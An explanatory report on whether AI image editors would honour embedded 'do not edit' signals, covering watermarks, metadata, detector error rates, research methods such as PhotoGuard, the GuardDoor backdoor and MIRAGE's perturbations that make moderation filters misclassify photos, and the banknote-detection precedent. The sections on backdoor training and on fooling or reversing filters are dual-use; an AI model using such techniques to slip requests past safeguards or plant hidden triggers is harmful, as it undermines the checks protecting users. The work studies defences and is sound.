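# Would AI developers build in refusals triggered by embedded protective signals?

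## What a protective signal is and how a model could refuse

A protective signal is a mark in or attached to a piece of content that indicates that software should not process the content in some way. Much imaging software already detects such a mark on banknotes and blocks scans of them, because central banks asked for this. Some researchers and companies now propose that AI developers build in similar refusals for marks that anyone could add to their own photos, drawings or texts.

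Suppose a woman runs a holiday photo of herself through a program before posting it. The program adds a pattern, too faint to see, that means "do not edit". A stranger saves the photo, uploads it to an AI image editor and asks for a version showing her in different clothes. The editor finds the pattern and returns a short notice instead of a picture.

For this to happen, the pattern must still be detectable when the stranger uploads the photo she posted. The editor then needs a detector, the software or part of a model that decides whether a protective signal is present. Finally, detection must lead to a refusal, meaning that the system declines the request by giving a message, an error or a useless output. This last step is voluntary. The pattern itself does not prevent editing, so a program that does not look for it will process the photo like any other.

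Most of what engineers know about the durability of such marks comes from the ones that Google, OpenAI and others put in pictures their own models produce, so that people can later find out where a picture came from. A protective signal differs in that it carries an instruction for the software that reads it. But both kinds of mark can use the same hidden pattern or file data, and both can lose it in the same ways, so the durability tests largely apply to protective signals too.

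### The forms a signal can take

| Form | After a screenshot | After recompression | In a direct copy | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pattern or label | Remains | Remains | Remains | Cropping, painting over |
| Hidden watermark | Usually remains | Usually remains | Remains | Deliberate removal, some AI edits |
| Text string | Remains only as a picture of the words | Remains | Remains | Deleting or changing a character |
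| File metadata | Lost | Often lost | Remains | Any tool or website that drops it |
| Account or platform setting | Lost | No effect on the platform | Lost off the platform | Uploading the file elsewhere |
| Fingerprint in a registry | Usually still matches | Matches if the method tolerates small changes | Matches | Cropping, filters, services that do not check |

A visible mark is the simplest of these and stays with the image when it is copied, but it is also the easiest to tamper with. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) judges visible marks easy to remove and forge, and therefore very unreliable for identifying where a picture came from. Forgery is a problem for protective signals too, since someone could stamp "do not edit" on a public-domain painting.

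A digital watermark is a machine-readable pattern hidden in the pixels, sound or text of a work. Usually, one neural network, the encoder, changes the picture slightly to add the pattern, and a second, the decoder, scores how likely it is that the pattern is present. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the system of this type that Google DeepMind built to mark Google's AI-generated images. They tested a version of it against 30 everyday changes, including compression, small rotations, cropping and photo-app filters. That version can hide 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, about seventeen letters of plain text. That is enough for "do not edit" plus an identification number, but not for a list of conditions.

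Deliberate removal is a much harder test for a watermark than everyday changes. Gowal and colleagues discuss one attack in which another generative model redraws the picture, which can remove the watermark. They regard perfect security as impossible and aim instead to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. Ordinary AI editing can also remove a watermark unintentionally. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) found that whether a robust watermark survives text-guided editing depends on the editor, and that retraining the decoder on edited images does not recover a lost watermark. It proposes making the editor preserve the watermark, which raised detection to between 97.8% and 100% with one current editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext. In the holiday example, the detector reads the photo before any editing, so this weakness does no harm at first. But if one tool ignores the watermark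 and edits the photo, its output may no longer carry the watermark, in which case a second editor that would have refused would not detect it.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The best-developed version is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares them to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. A digital signature reveals any change to the packet but cannot stop anyone from deleting it, and the guidance warns that a screenshot or careless re-export can remove it. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* notes that platforms may also remove the data because their software does not yet support the standard. This is a problem for a protective signal, because the editor cannot tell a photo that lost its "do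 not edit" label from one whose owner never objected to editing.

A text string is a fixed sequence of characters that software looks for in its input. Copying and pasting preserves it, but a screenshot turns it into an image, which a system may or may not read and treat as the same string. Changing one letter prevents an exact match. Anyone who knows the string can add it to their own text or somebody else's.

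An account or platform setting is stored in a company's database, not in the file, so compression and cropping do not affect it while the photo stays on that company's service. When the stranger saves the photo and uploads it elsewhere, the setting does not go with it.

Fingerprints also leave the file untouched, but they can work across companies. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the content, and a registry stores it for later comparison. StopNCII.org, which Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share, already runs such a registry. The person's device computes the hash, the image never leaves the device, and participating platforms check uploads against the hash. According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, cropping an image or adding a filter may break the match, and the service works only with platforms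 that have joined. A "do not edit" registry would need every editor to join and would have to hold far more images. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that fingerprinting cannot support high-confidence validation and can become costly at scale.

C2PA recommends combining metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint, so that if the metadata is lost, a surviving watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a stored copy. A protective signal built this way would survive a screenshot, but the editor would have to run several detectors and consult an outside database on every upload. Competing schemes would add to the work because, as Srinivasan points out, a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. To honor every mark in circulation, an editor would need the cooperation of everyone who issues one.

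### Where the refusal can sit

The most obvious place for such a refusal is a moderation filter, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block a request before the main model answers. Large image services already use such filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check on each request before it reaches the image model, then a second model that examines the text and every uploaded image, and a final check on the finished picture. A watermark detector could run alongside the check on uploads. The card lists no such detector, and the checks it describes look for content that breaks OpenAI's policies, regardless of any marks in the photo.

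The company that runs a filter can quickly switch it off or replace it without changing the model. Users cannot, but they can learn from each refusal, cropping or blurring a photo slightly and trying again until the filter accepts it. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of queries to a detector for similar reasons. Anyone who installs the model on a private computer can simply leave the filter out.

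Developers could instead train the refusal into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, they would show the model many marked inputs, each paired with a refusal or a spoiled picture, until it learned to respond that way. One version in the research literature is the protective backdoor, in which a hidden trigger in the input makes the model produce a useless output. Every copy of the model includes the behavior, since there is no separate part to leave out. This also makes the behavior hard to adjust, because a developer who finds that the model refuses the wrong photos has to retrain it. Only the company can remove the behavior while the weights stay on its servers, but if it publishes them, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the behavior away.

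The third possibility is a rule in the surrounding product. According to the *Sora 2* system card, when OpenAI released the video generator, it restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person and all uploads of video. The video rule needs no detector for protective marks, because software only has to recognize a video file. It misses no videos, but it also turns away every user with a harmless clip. A rule about protective signals would be narrower and would need a detector. As with any product rule, the company could drop it by changing a setting, and another company building on the same model would not have to adopt it.

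A service can use more than one of these at once, and the refusals then add up. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier image generator on thousands of machine-written conversations. With filters alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 96.9% of cases and avoided refusing acceptable requests in 89.9%. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the safety figure to 97.5% but lowered the figure for acceptable requests to 83.0%. The tests did not use everyday traffic or involve protective signals. Still, the tradeoff was poor for legitimate users, because refusals of acceptable requests rose by about seven percentage points while safety improved by less than one.

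### Why rare marks produce many wrong refusals

A detector can miss a marked input (a false negative) or treat an unmarked input as marked (a false positive). A false positive causes the model to refuse a legitimate user. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked inputs that the detector treats as marked, and even a tiny rate can produce many wrong refusals.

A hypothetical AI photo editor receives 100 million photos a day, and 1% of them carry a protective signal. Its detector catches 95% of marked photos and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The editor correctly refuses 950,000 of the 1 million marked photos and misses 50,000. It also refuses 99,000 of the 99 million unmarked photos. About one refusal in eleven is therefore a mistake, a rate that a company might tolerate.

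Now let only 0.01% of uploads carry the mark, which is more realistic for a scheme in its first years. The detector is exactly as good as before. It correctly refuses 9,500 photos and wrongly refuses about 100,000, so that more than nine refusals in ten hit someone whose photo had no mark. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads with a mark, *d* the share of marked photos that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

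share of refusals that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *d p*].

When *p* is very small, wrong refusals far outnumber right ones unless *f* is even smaller. In the second case, *f* would have to be below roughly 1 in 10,500 for right refusals to outnumber wrong ones.

The numbers are invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that its image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week, or more than half a billion a day. If a fifth of those began with an uploaded photo, that would be slightly over 100 million uploads a day. The 0.1% false-positive rate is the one Gowal and colleagues used when comparing their watermark with its rivals.

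*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a method with better rates. It detected 90% of a model's marked images even after cropping to a tenth of their size, with one false positive per million images. In the second case above, those rates would give 9,000 correct refusals and about 100 wrong ones, so false positives are not a fatal objection to a well-made watermark. They are a bigger problem for fingerprints, because a larger registry offers more chances of an accidental match, and Gowal and colleagues find that false positives grow with the size of the database.

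A developer can also trade one error for the other by adjusting the score a photo needs before the system counts it as marked. A higher threshold means fewer wrong refusals but more missed marks. Gowal and colleagues describe a decision rule that lets the detector abstain in doubtful cases, where an editor could ask the user about the photo before refusing. None of this helps against forgery. If someone copies the mark onto a photo that is not theirs, the detector correctly finds the mark, but the refusal is still unjustified.

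### Four questions for every case

Companies have encountered marks of this kind before, on banknotes, in printers and in television broadcasts, and AI companies have begun to encounter them too. The technology varies considerably, but four questions apply to every case.

The first is who adopted the mark, and why. A developer that honors a protective signal has to run a detector and disappoint some users, while most of the benefit goes to someone else, such as the woman in the photo. Developers may do it anyway because a law requires it, because a powerful institution asks and supplies the detector for free, or because they fear a scandal. These motives may not extend to a mark that private individuals add to their own pictures.

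There is nearly always some way to circumvent a protection, so what matters is how much skill it takes and how many people bother. Srinivasan argues that watermarks for AI output can realistically aim to raise the barrier enough to catch most content from popular models, but will be of limited use where the stakes are high. A "do not edit" mark could likewise stop casual strangers but not determined ones.

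The third question is how much the mark hindered legitimate users, whether through false positives or through correct detections that blocked a lawful purpose, such as a photographer retouching her own marked picture.

Open-source leakage occurs when a safeguard loses its effect because software that anyone can alter either lacks it or can have it removed. The same problem arises in AI with open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and change them on their own computer. How much protection is lost depends on how good the open alternatives are and how easily an ordinary user can switch to them.

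## Research proposals to make image editors refuse protected photos

In 2023, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published one of the first proposals, PhotoGuard, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. PhotoGuard changes a photo imperceptibly before publication so that AI editing of it fails, an approach called image immunization. A photo's owner can do this without asking the company behind the editor, but Salman and colleagues concluded that the protection would not last unless the companies took part. Later proposals are designed either to involve the companies or to work without them.

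### PhotoGuard and the problem of later models

PhotoGuard targets latent diffusion models, the type behind the popular open-source image generators of the time. Such an editor works in three steps. An encoder compresses the photo into a much shorter set of numbers, its latent code. A second network starts from a noisy version of this code and removes the noise little by little, guided by the user's text. A decoder then turns the result into a picture. The simpler version of PhotoGuard interferes with the first step. It searches for the slight change to the photo, δ, that minimizes

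‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *z*‖²

where *x* is the photo, *E* the encoder and *z* the latent code of some other image, such as a plain gray one. No color value may change by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To a person the photo looks much the same, but its latent code is now close to that of a gray image, so the editor has little of the real photo to work with.

In one example, Salman and colleagues took a photo of two men watching tennis and asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model, to place them at a wedding. When the photo was immunized in this way, the model's output had visible flaws but still showed the men in wedding suits, because the user's text still guided the edit. A second version of PhotoGuard computes the change to the photo against the whole editing process, to turn the final picture gray or into random noise, and with this version the suits disappeared. It needs far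 more memory, and even on a large graphics processor the researchers could run the calculation through only a few of the editing steps.

They also made 60 edits of various images and compared them with edits of the unprotected originals. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when two sets of pictures have the same statistics and grows as they differ. Random noise of the same strength gave a distance of 83, the simpler version of PhotoGuard 131 and the full version 168. PhotoGuard therefore changed the edits much more than random noise did, at least on the model it was designed for.

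Salman and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Cropping, rotating or filtering the photo might remove the protection, though they expected better perturbations to withstand this. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a perturbation exploits the quirks of a particular model, and later models may not have the same quirks. In the holiday example, the stranger can keep his copy of the woman's photo for years and try it with every new editor, and she has no way to update the protection on that copy.

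Salman and colleagues propose that developers, users and the platforms that host photos collaborate, and that policy should "encourage—or compel" them to do so, though they don't specify how it would compel them. A developer would offer a service that immunizes photos against its own models. When it trained a new model, it would also plant the perturbations already in circulation as backdoors, so that the new model would fail on photos immunized earlier. For models that are already public, the service could compute ordinary perturbations.

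Under the proposal, the perturbation at first works because of an accidental weakness in the model, whether or not the developer approves. It becomes a protective signal once the developer deliberately trains later models to respond to it.

Salman and colleagues argue that their proposal could succeed where other protective noise has stopped working, because the "attacker" who makes the perturbation is the model's own developer. The developer also makes the future models, so it can ensure that the perturbation still works on them. Normally an outsider makes the perturbation, and the developer is free to build a model that it does not affect. They give the example of people who add noise to their photos to spoil the training of facial recognition systems, which a company can often defeat simply by waiting for a better model.

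This is a good answer to the technical problem because it shows that a willing developer could keep its promise to people who protected their photos years earlier. But it gives the developer no reason to make that promise. Keeping it would also require the developer to train every new model on the old triggers and test that they still worked. A photo would lose its protection if the company closed or stopped doing this.

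Newer evidence supports the worry that perturbations may not transfer between models. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed both versions of PhotoGuard against FLUX.2 Klein, a current open-weight editor, then sent the protected photos to commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Between 2% and 13% of the edits failed, according to an AI judge, and some of those failures may have been ordinary editing mistakes. The commercial editors were different models, not successors of FLUX.2 Klein, but the photo's owner has the same problem in both cases because she cannot compute a perturbation against a model she has no access to.

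### GuardDoor: training the response into the editor

A protective backdoor avoids this difficulty by changing the editor as well as the photo. *Attack as Defense* (2024) tried one on LaMa, a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. The protection lowered the filled-in pictures' scores from 0.503 to 0.167 on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The fullest proposal for text-guided editors is *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025), from Pennsylvania State University. The company behind an editor would mark photos on request and train its model to fail on them.

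Zeng and colleagues wanted the scheme's trigger to be invisible to people, survive ordinary processing and differ from photo to photo. If every photo carried the same pattern, someone could have a few of their own photos marked, work out the pattern and subtract it from other people's.

The trigger is the set of faint, fine-grained errors left by the variational autoencoder, the pair of networks that a latent diffusion model uses to compress and rebuild a picture. The errors depend on the picture's content, and the rebuilt picture still looks like the original. To mark a photo, the company runs it through the autoencoder once and returns the rebuilt copy.

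Next, the company retrains the editor's encoder to minimize the following loss, a number that measures how far the encoder is from the desired behavior:

loss = *D*(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *x*) + *α* · *D*(*f*(*h*(*x*)), *f*(*b*))

Here *x* is an ordinary training image, *f* is the encoder being trained, and *g* is the editor's decoder, which stays fixed. The original autoencoder, *h*, adds the trigger, so *h*(*x*) is the marked copy of the image. The target, *b*, is an all-black image, and *D* measures the distance between two images or two latent codes. The weight *α*, which Zeng and colleagues set to 0.5, determines how much the second term counts.

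The first term keeps the editor useful by penalizing changes to an unmarked image when it passes through the encoder and decoder. The second term creates the backdoor by penalizing any difference between the latent code of a marked image and that of a black one. After training, a marked photo turns black before any editing begins, whatever the user asks for. The developer does not have to retrain the much larger network that performs the edit.

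A photo owner would then send a picture to the company, receive a marked copy and publish that copy. If a stranger uploaded it to the company's editor, the editor would return a black or meaningless image. GuardDoor includes no message explaining why, so an honest user who tried to edit a marked photo might well conclude that the editor was broken.

Zeng and colleagues tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 3,600 images for training and 400 for testing, half celebrity photos and half paintings. They also tried several ways to remove the protection. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10, with higher scores for stronger protection.

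| Treatment of the protected image | GuardDoor | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.98 | 5.58 |
| JPEG compression | 8.21 | 4.47 |
| IMPRESS, the strongest purification tested | 7.18 | 4.13 |

IMPRESS is a program that detects protective noise and tries to restore the original photo. On faces from a separate collection, GuardDoor's score fell further under IMPRESS, to 6.29. Even after the worst attack, GuardDoor scored higher than PhotoGuard did without an attack.

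However, the scoring favors GuardDoor. GPT-4o was told to give 10 points only to an image that is "completely obfuscated", for example black or gray, and GuardDoor aims to produce a black image. The comparison used the simpler version of PhotoGuard, which tends to produce a spoiled picture that still resembles something. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticizes the common practice of judging protection by how different the edited pictures look. It proposes counting protection as successful when the result does not match the request or is badly degraded. A black picture passes by either standard. A score of 7.18 is harder to interpret, because it does not show how often the stranger got the edit he wanted.

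GuardDoor's speed advantage is clearer. It marked a photo in 0.031 seconds, while PhotoGuard took 11.8 seconds because it has to run a new search for every image. At those rates, a single processor would mark a million photos in under nine hours with GuardDoor and in about 137 days with PhotoGuard. A large company could therefore use GuardDoor to mark photos for anyone who asked.

### Gaps in the GuardDoor design

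The trigger consists of the traces that an autoencoder leaves, and every picture that a latent diffusion model generates comes out of an autoencoder's decoder. An AI-generated picture might therefore carry the trigger even though nobody asked for protection. Zeng and colleagues do not examine this problem.

The risk of a mistaken refusal is greatest for pictures the editor itself produced. In the experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.1's own autoencoder added the trigger, and the retrained editor kept the same decoder. Suppose a user asks the editor to brighten a photo and then, in a second request, to remove a lamppost. The brightened picture has passed through that decoder, so the encoder might treat it as a marked photo and return a black image. This would make the product useless for people who edit in several rounds, as many do.

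Whether this would happen is an open question, because all the test images were photographs or paintings. The retrained model rebuilt unmarked images of those kinds almost as accurately as before, but the researchers report no false-positive rate and no test on pictures from Stable Diffusion or any other generator. Such a test would take little effort, and a developer would surely want to see the results before adopting the method, because wrong refusals can easily outnumber right ones when marked photos are rare.

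The same gap makes some of the robustness results hard to interpret. Two of the tools Zeng and colleagues used to attack the trigger were latent diffusion models, one that redraws the picture slightly and one that enlarges it. Both pass the picture through an autoencoder, which may add traces like those the encoder has learned to react to. GuardDoor scored above 9 against both, but part of that score could come from the tools putting a trigger back in. Running unmarked photos through the same tools would have shown whether they add a trigger on their own.

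Using an invisible watermark as the trigger could avoid these problems, because ordinary generated pictures would contain one by accident much less often. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) showed that a developer can train an image editor to produce a fixed output whenever the input contains an existing type of invisible watermark. The paper presents this as an attack on the editor's users, but the same training could protect photos.

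GuardDoor protects a photo only against the participating company's editor, so the stranger can upload it to a competitor's. If competitors joined, they would have to agree on one trigger or each add their own. A shared trigger would be much easier for photo owners, who could mark each picture once. With separate triggers, owners would have to send each photo to every company in turn, and passing it through one autoencoder after another might damage the earlier marks. The experiment covers only one model, so it provides no evidence on either arrangement.

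In the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, the owner sends a photo to the company and receives a protected copy, but the procedure includes no check that the sender owns the photo. Someone could submit a news photo and circulate the marked copy. The damage would be limited because unmarked copies would remain editable, but the marked one might spread more widely. Checking ownership would be hard because most people have no document proving that they took a holiday snapshot. The person in the picture is also often not the one who took it.

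In the tested version, the company could not enforce such a check because the autoencoder that adds the trigger is public, so anyone can mark any picture. To control who adds the trigger, the company would have to use a private autoencoder. It would also have to keep users from obtaining the original encoder, since swapping it back in would remove the backdoor.

Marking also has drawbacks for honest owners. They must send the company their unprotected photos, perhaps including the ones they most want to keep from AI companies, and store the originals if they ever want to use the editor on them. Photos that are already online stay unprotected.

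Developers do have reasons to make a model respond to a hidden trigger, but these mostly concern protecting their own property. *VisiLock* describes an editing model that works only if the input contains a visual trigger, so that people who download the weights without authorization cannot use it. Even this kind of safeguard is uncommon. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds safeguards within models much less developed than methods for proving ownership afterward. If companies seldom build in triggers to protect their own models, they have even less reason to do so for strangers' photos.

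### MIRAGE: using the filters that already exist

Nasery and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, triggers refusals using the moderation filters that commercial image editors already have. If the filter classifies a photo as forbidden, the editor won't edit it, whatever the user requests. MIRAGE alters a harmless photo so that the filter misclassifies it as forbidden. For example, a person still sees an ordinary picture of a cat, but the filter classifies it as sexually explicit.

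The companies keep their filters secret, so the researchers worked with eight public models instead. Most of these convert pictures into lists of numbers in such a way that similar content gets similar numbers, and one is itself a public moderation model. The method starts with a small set of explicit images and phrases and looks for the slight change to the photo, δ, that maximizes

φ₁(*x* + δ) + φ₂(*x* + δ) + … + φ₈(*x* + δ)

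where each φ measures how closely one of the models associates the changed photo with the explicit set. The reasoning is that a change that misleads many different models at once will probably mislead a secret one too. The search compares both the whole photo and small patches of it, which turned out to be essential for large pictures. It takes about 15 minutes per photo on one graphics processor.

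In June 2026, Nasery and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 148 images. OpenAI's GPT-Image refused to edit all of them, Google's Gemini editor refused 88.5%, and xAI's Grok refused 94%. With the best earlier method, none of the three refused more than 14.2%. MIRAGE is therefore the first of these methods to work well on the editors most people use, and it needed no help from their makers.

The researchers then considered two kinds of adversary. A weak one uses only ordinary image processing, while a strong one can also run AI models at home. The tests used 48 photos of people, and without tampering, all three editors refused to edit every one.

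| What the adversary does first | GPT-Image refuses | Gemini refuses | Grok refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a screenshot (weak) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Converts to grayscale (weak) | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| Crops to a square, adjusts contrast and sharpens (weak) | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleans the photo with a local AI editor (strong) | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| Reverses the method with four public models (strong) | 8% | 11% | 6% |

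The last row describes someone who knows how MIRAGE works and alters the protected photo so that the filter is more likely to treat it as harmless, using less computing power than the owner used to protect it. Even when the edit went through, the result sometimes no longer looked like the same person, especially with GPT-Image, so the protection still worked in some of those cases. It mostly failed in them with Gemini and Grok. Someone who edits the photo on their own computer avoids the filter altogether.

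A casual stranger would probably give up, and Nasery and colleagues claim only to make abuse harder. However, the protection reduces picture quality, and the changes become visible at higher strengths. At half the strength, the refusal rate for otherwise untouched photos fell to between 75% and 90%, and at a quarter it fell to between 17% and 50%.

Nasery and colleagues are optimistic that companies will let this continue. They argue that producing a harmful picture can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while refusing a harmless edit does them little harm, so companies set their filters to err on the side of refusal. This explains well why MIRAGE works now, but it is less convincing as a prediction. A company may accept some wrong refusals because it cannot reduce them without letting harmful requests through. But if it can correct one cause of wrong refusals and leave the rest of the filter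 as strict as before, it has no reason to keep accepting them.

Developers also have a security reason to correct it. Nasery and colleagues report that other researchers have used a similar technique for the opposite purpose, to get forbidden requests past the moderation of commercial models. Both techniques work because tiny changes to the pixels can reverse the filter's decision. Any general fix would make the filter harder to mislead in either direction, so MIRAGE might stop working even if the developer had never heard of it.

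Developers may also object to the false label. A filter that classifies a holiday photo as explicit distorts the company's abuse statistics and may count against the uploader's account, even if the uploader owns the photo. The owner's social network might also hide or remove the picture if it uses a similar filter, and for a photo of a child, a false match with sexual content could have much more serious consequences. The researchers tested only the three editors, so the size of these risks is unknown.

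Grok's refusal rate for photos protected with MIRAGE changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because of updates that xAI did not announce. MIRAGE is therefore vulnerable to later updates, much as PhotoGuard is to later models. Its protection depends on the filter staying the same rather than the editing model, and the filter is easier to replace.

Still, the experiment shows that upload checks at three major companies can already block an edit regardless of what the user asks for. If those checks also detected an agreed mark, they could block edits to a protected photo without having to mistake it for pornography.

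### What owners can achieve without developers

Protection for photos against strangers' edits with open-weight models has improved a good deal since PhotoGuard, partly because researchers can use the public weights to compute a perturbation against the exact model a stranger might use.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) designed *BlurGuard* to make protective noise harder to remove. They observed that the noise from earlier methods is concentrated in very fine detail, where natural photos contain little. JPEG compression therefore discards much of the noise, and cleaning programs can easily tell it apart from the photo. BlurGuard blurs the noise by different amounts in different regions, so that its mix of coarse and fine patterns resembles the photo's.

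They then let the adversary try seven cleaning methods and keep the best result for each photo. BlurGuard retained 92.9% of its original effect, and the earlier methods retained between 38.5% and 48.4%. Those percentages exaggerate the improvement, because BlurGuard's effect was weaker to begin with. The FID between edits of protected and unprotected photos, which measures the effect, fell from 116 to 108 for BlurGuard and from 202 to 92 for PhotoGuard. BlurGuard's effect after cleaning, which is what matters against a determined adversary, was therefore about 17% larger than PhotoGuard's. The adversary can also use cleaning methods invented after the photo went online.

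*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a current editor, FLUX.2. Editors of this type copy details from the source photo through attention, a calculation that gives each part of the new picture a set of weights over the parts of the old one. High weights on an eye, for instance, let the model reproduce that eye. VETO changes the photo to spread these weights out by maximizing their entropy, the sum of −*a* log *a* over all the weights *a*. The model can then no longer pick out the details to copy.

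VETO reduced the share of successful edits on 300 tasks from 81% to 3.3%, with a maximum pixel change a quarter of the one PhotoGuard used. The tasks included placing a person in a new scene, which earlier methods had handled badly. Photos protected against one version of FLUX.2 also kept edit success at 6% or less on four related models, including a distilled version, one retrained for a particular style and a smaller model from the same family. A perturbation can therefore keep working after its target model is replaced, at least if the replacement is a close relative. Protecting photos against an unrelated editor, FIBO-Edit, required including that model in the calculation. Perturbations computed against both models reduced edit success to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit.

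Cropping and compression substantially weaken VETO. The researchers also tested a tougher version, computed on many randomly altered copies of the photo. When they compressed and then resized protected photos to simulate a social network upload, edits still succeeded at 55% of the normal rate, which is a serious limitation for photos people share online. The tougher version did even worse against one of the stronger cleaning methods.

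The methods also differ in what the stranger gets back. PhotoGuard spoils the edited picture, which can leave a distorted version of somebody's face in circulation. *NullEdit* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to make the editor return the photo almost unchanged. The paper studies two open editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, in which a vision-language model interprets the photo and the instruction together, then passes its interpretation to the part that generates the image. NullEdit pushes this interpretation away from the requested edit and toward what the model would produce if the user had asked for no change.

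The two forces have to balance. When the pull toward "no change" was too weak, the output collapsed, and a face detector found no face in more than 93% of the pictures. When the pull was too strong, the edit went through. At equal weights, the method suppressed edits on both editors. It also worked for requests the researchers had left out of the calculation, keeping over 90% of its effect. This is probably the best outcome so far for the woman in the photo, because it leaves no fake, not even a bad one. An honest user would find it as puzzling as GuardDoor's black image. The main experiments did not cover compressed photos or commercial editors.

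*DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that gap. It used only a public vision-language model to compute a single protected copy of each photo, then tested that copy on the same two editors. On 200 tasks, the protection reduced how well the output followed the instruction by at least 71.6% compared with the best earlier defense, and it remained the most effective method after compression or resizing. It works across editors because they use the same vision-language model, so it may stop working if a developer replaces that model.

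Grebe and colleagues point out that GuardDoor and MIRAGE both rely on safeguards that someone with an unrestricted editor can remove. Their own method needs access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not provide for their best editors. To protect a photo against both unrestricted and commercial editors, its owner would need to combine both kinds of perturbation. Nasery and colleagues tried this by adding PhotoGuard's objective to MIRAGE's. In the few examples they show, the commercial editors refused to edit the photo and a local FLUX model produced a spoiled edit, but the owner has to guess which local model a stranger will use.

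## How central banks got imaging software to block banknotes

Around 2000, when people had begun to copy money with home computers, central banks persuaded several large makers of imaging products to build in a banknote detector. So companies will sometimes add a refusal that mainly benefits somebody else. The owner of a holiday photo has a similar problem, because they cannot make OpenAI or Google respect a mark on it, but they lack advantages that the banks had.

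In May 2000, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of wealthy industrial countries, met in Basel to discuss the threat. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' own international organization, reported in its *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) that the governors had authorized a group of central banks to develop a system against computer-based counterfeiting and called on industry to support it. The group had already begun approaching manufacturers and software developers. In *Making money*, the trade newsletter Fraud Intelligence quoted a BIS spokeswoman as saying that the technology would "interfere with the unauthorised reproduction of banknotes."

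The Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) detects protected banknotes in an image and stops the program or device from processing that image. It belongs to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which had 27 member banks in March 2004, when BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced the system. Some products had already contained it for months.

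Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, wrote the detector for the banks. According to Murdoch and Laurie (2004), in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, the companies that built the code into their products got it for free but could not see how it worked. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman confirmed in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* that the code was free, but declined to say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements.

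The secrecy was meant to keep counterfeiters from learning how to defeat the detector. It also required a lot of trust from manufacturers, who had to put an outside organization's sealed component into their products and answer to customers if it caused problems. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, wondered at the time how closely the banks had let Adobe study the code. An AI company would probably ask the same question about an outside detector, since it would have to run it on every photo its users upload.

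### The companies that joined

Adobe, the best-known adopter, released Photoshop CS with the CDS in October 2003. Murdoch and Laurie also list Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, printer drivers from HP and scanner software from Canon. PhotoImpact, an image editor from the Taiwanese company Ulead, blocked banknotes too. Microsoft said it had not built the technology into Windows, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press story from January 2004.

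These products cover different stages of counterfeiting. To make a fake note at home, a person has to scan a real one, usually clean up the image in an editor, and print it. A detector in the scanner software can block the scan, and one in the printer driver can block the printing, so someone who switches to an editor without the CDS may still be stopped at another stage. In AI photo editing, the stranger already has the photo as a file and wants another file back, so the editor is usually the only product that can refuse.

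### Why Adobe agreed

Adobe says on its current help page, *Photoshop and CDS*, that it included the system at the CBCDG's request. *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), a web page by Steven Murdoch, then a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, reports that Adobe and Jasc said adding the code was optional.

A request from 27 central banks, however, carries more weight than one from a photographer. Adobe sold software in all of their countries, and Kevin Connor, its director of product management, wrote in January 2004 that the company wanted to be a good corporate citizen where it did business. He also argued that customers benefited, because nobody compensates a person who unknowingly accepts a fake note. That benefit is real but very small for each customer. People also don't notice when they have been spared a fake note, whereas a Photoshop user who cannot scan a banknote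 notices the restriction immediately.

The feature was also a small burden for Adobe. The company did not have to develop the detector, and it said the check slowed Photoshop by only a fraction of a second. Connor told the Associated Press that the average consumer would never encounter the feature. This is probably true, since few people have reason to edit banknotes. A "do not edit" mark on family photos and portraits would affect more users, because people often upload such images to AI editors.

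According to Murdoch, Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions of the detector because they produced too many false positives. People rarely open images of banknotes in Photoshop, so even a small error rate could have meant more wrong refusals than right ones, and each wrong one would have looked like a fault in a $649 program.

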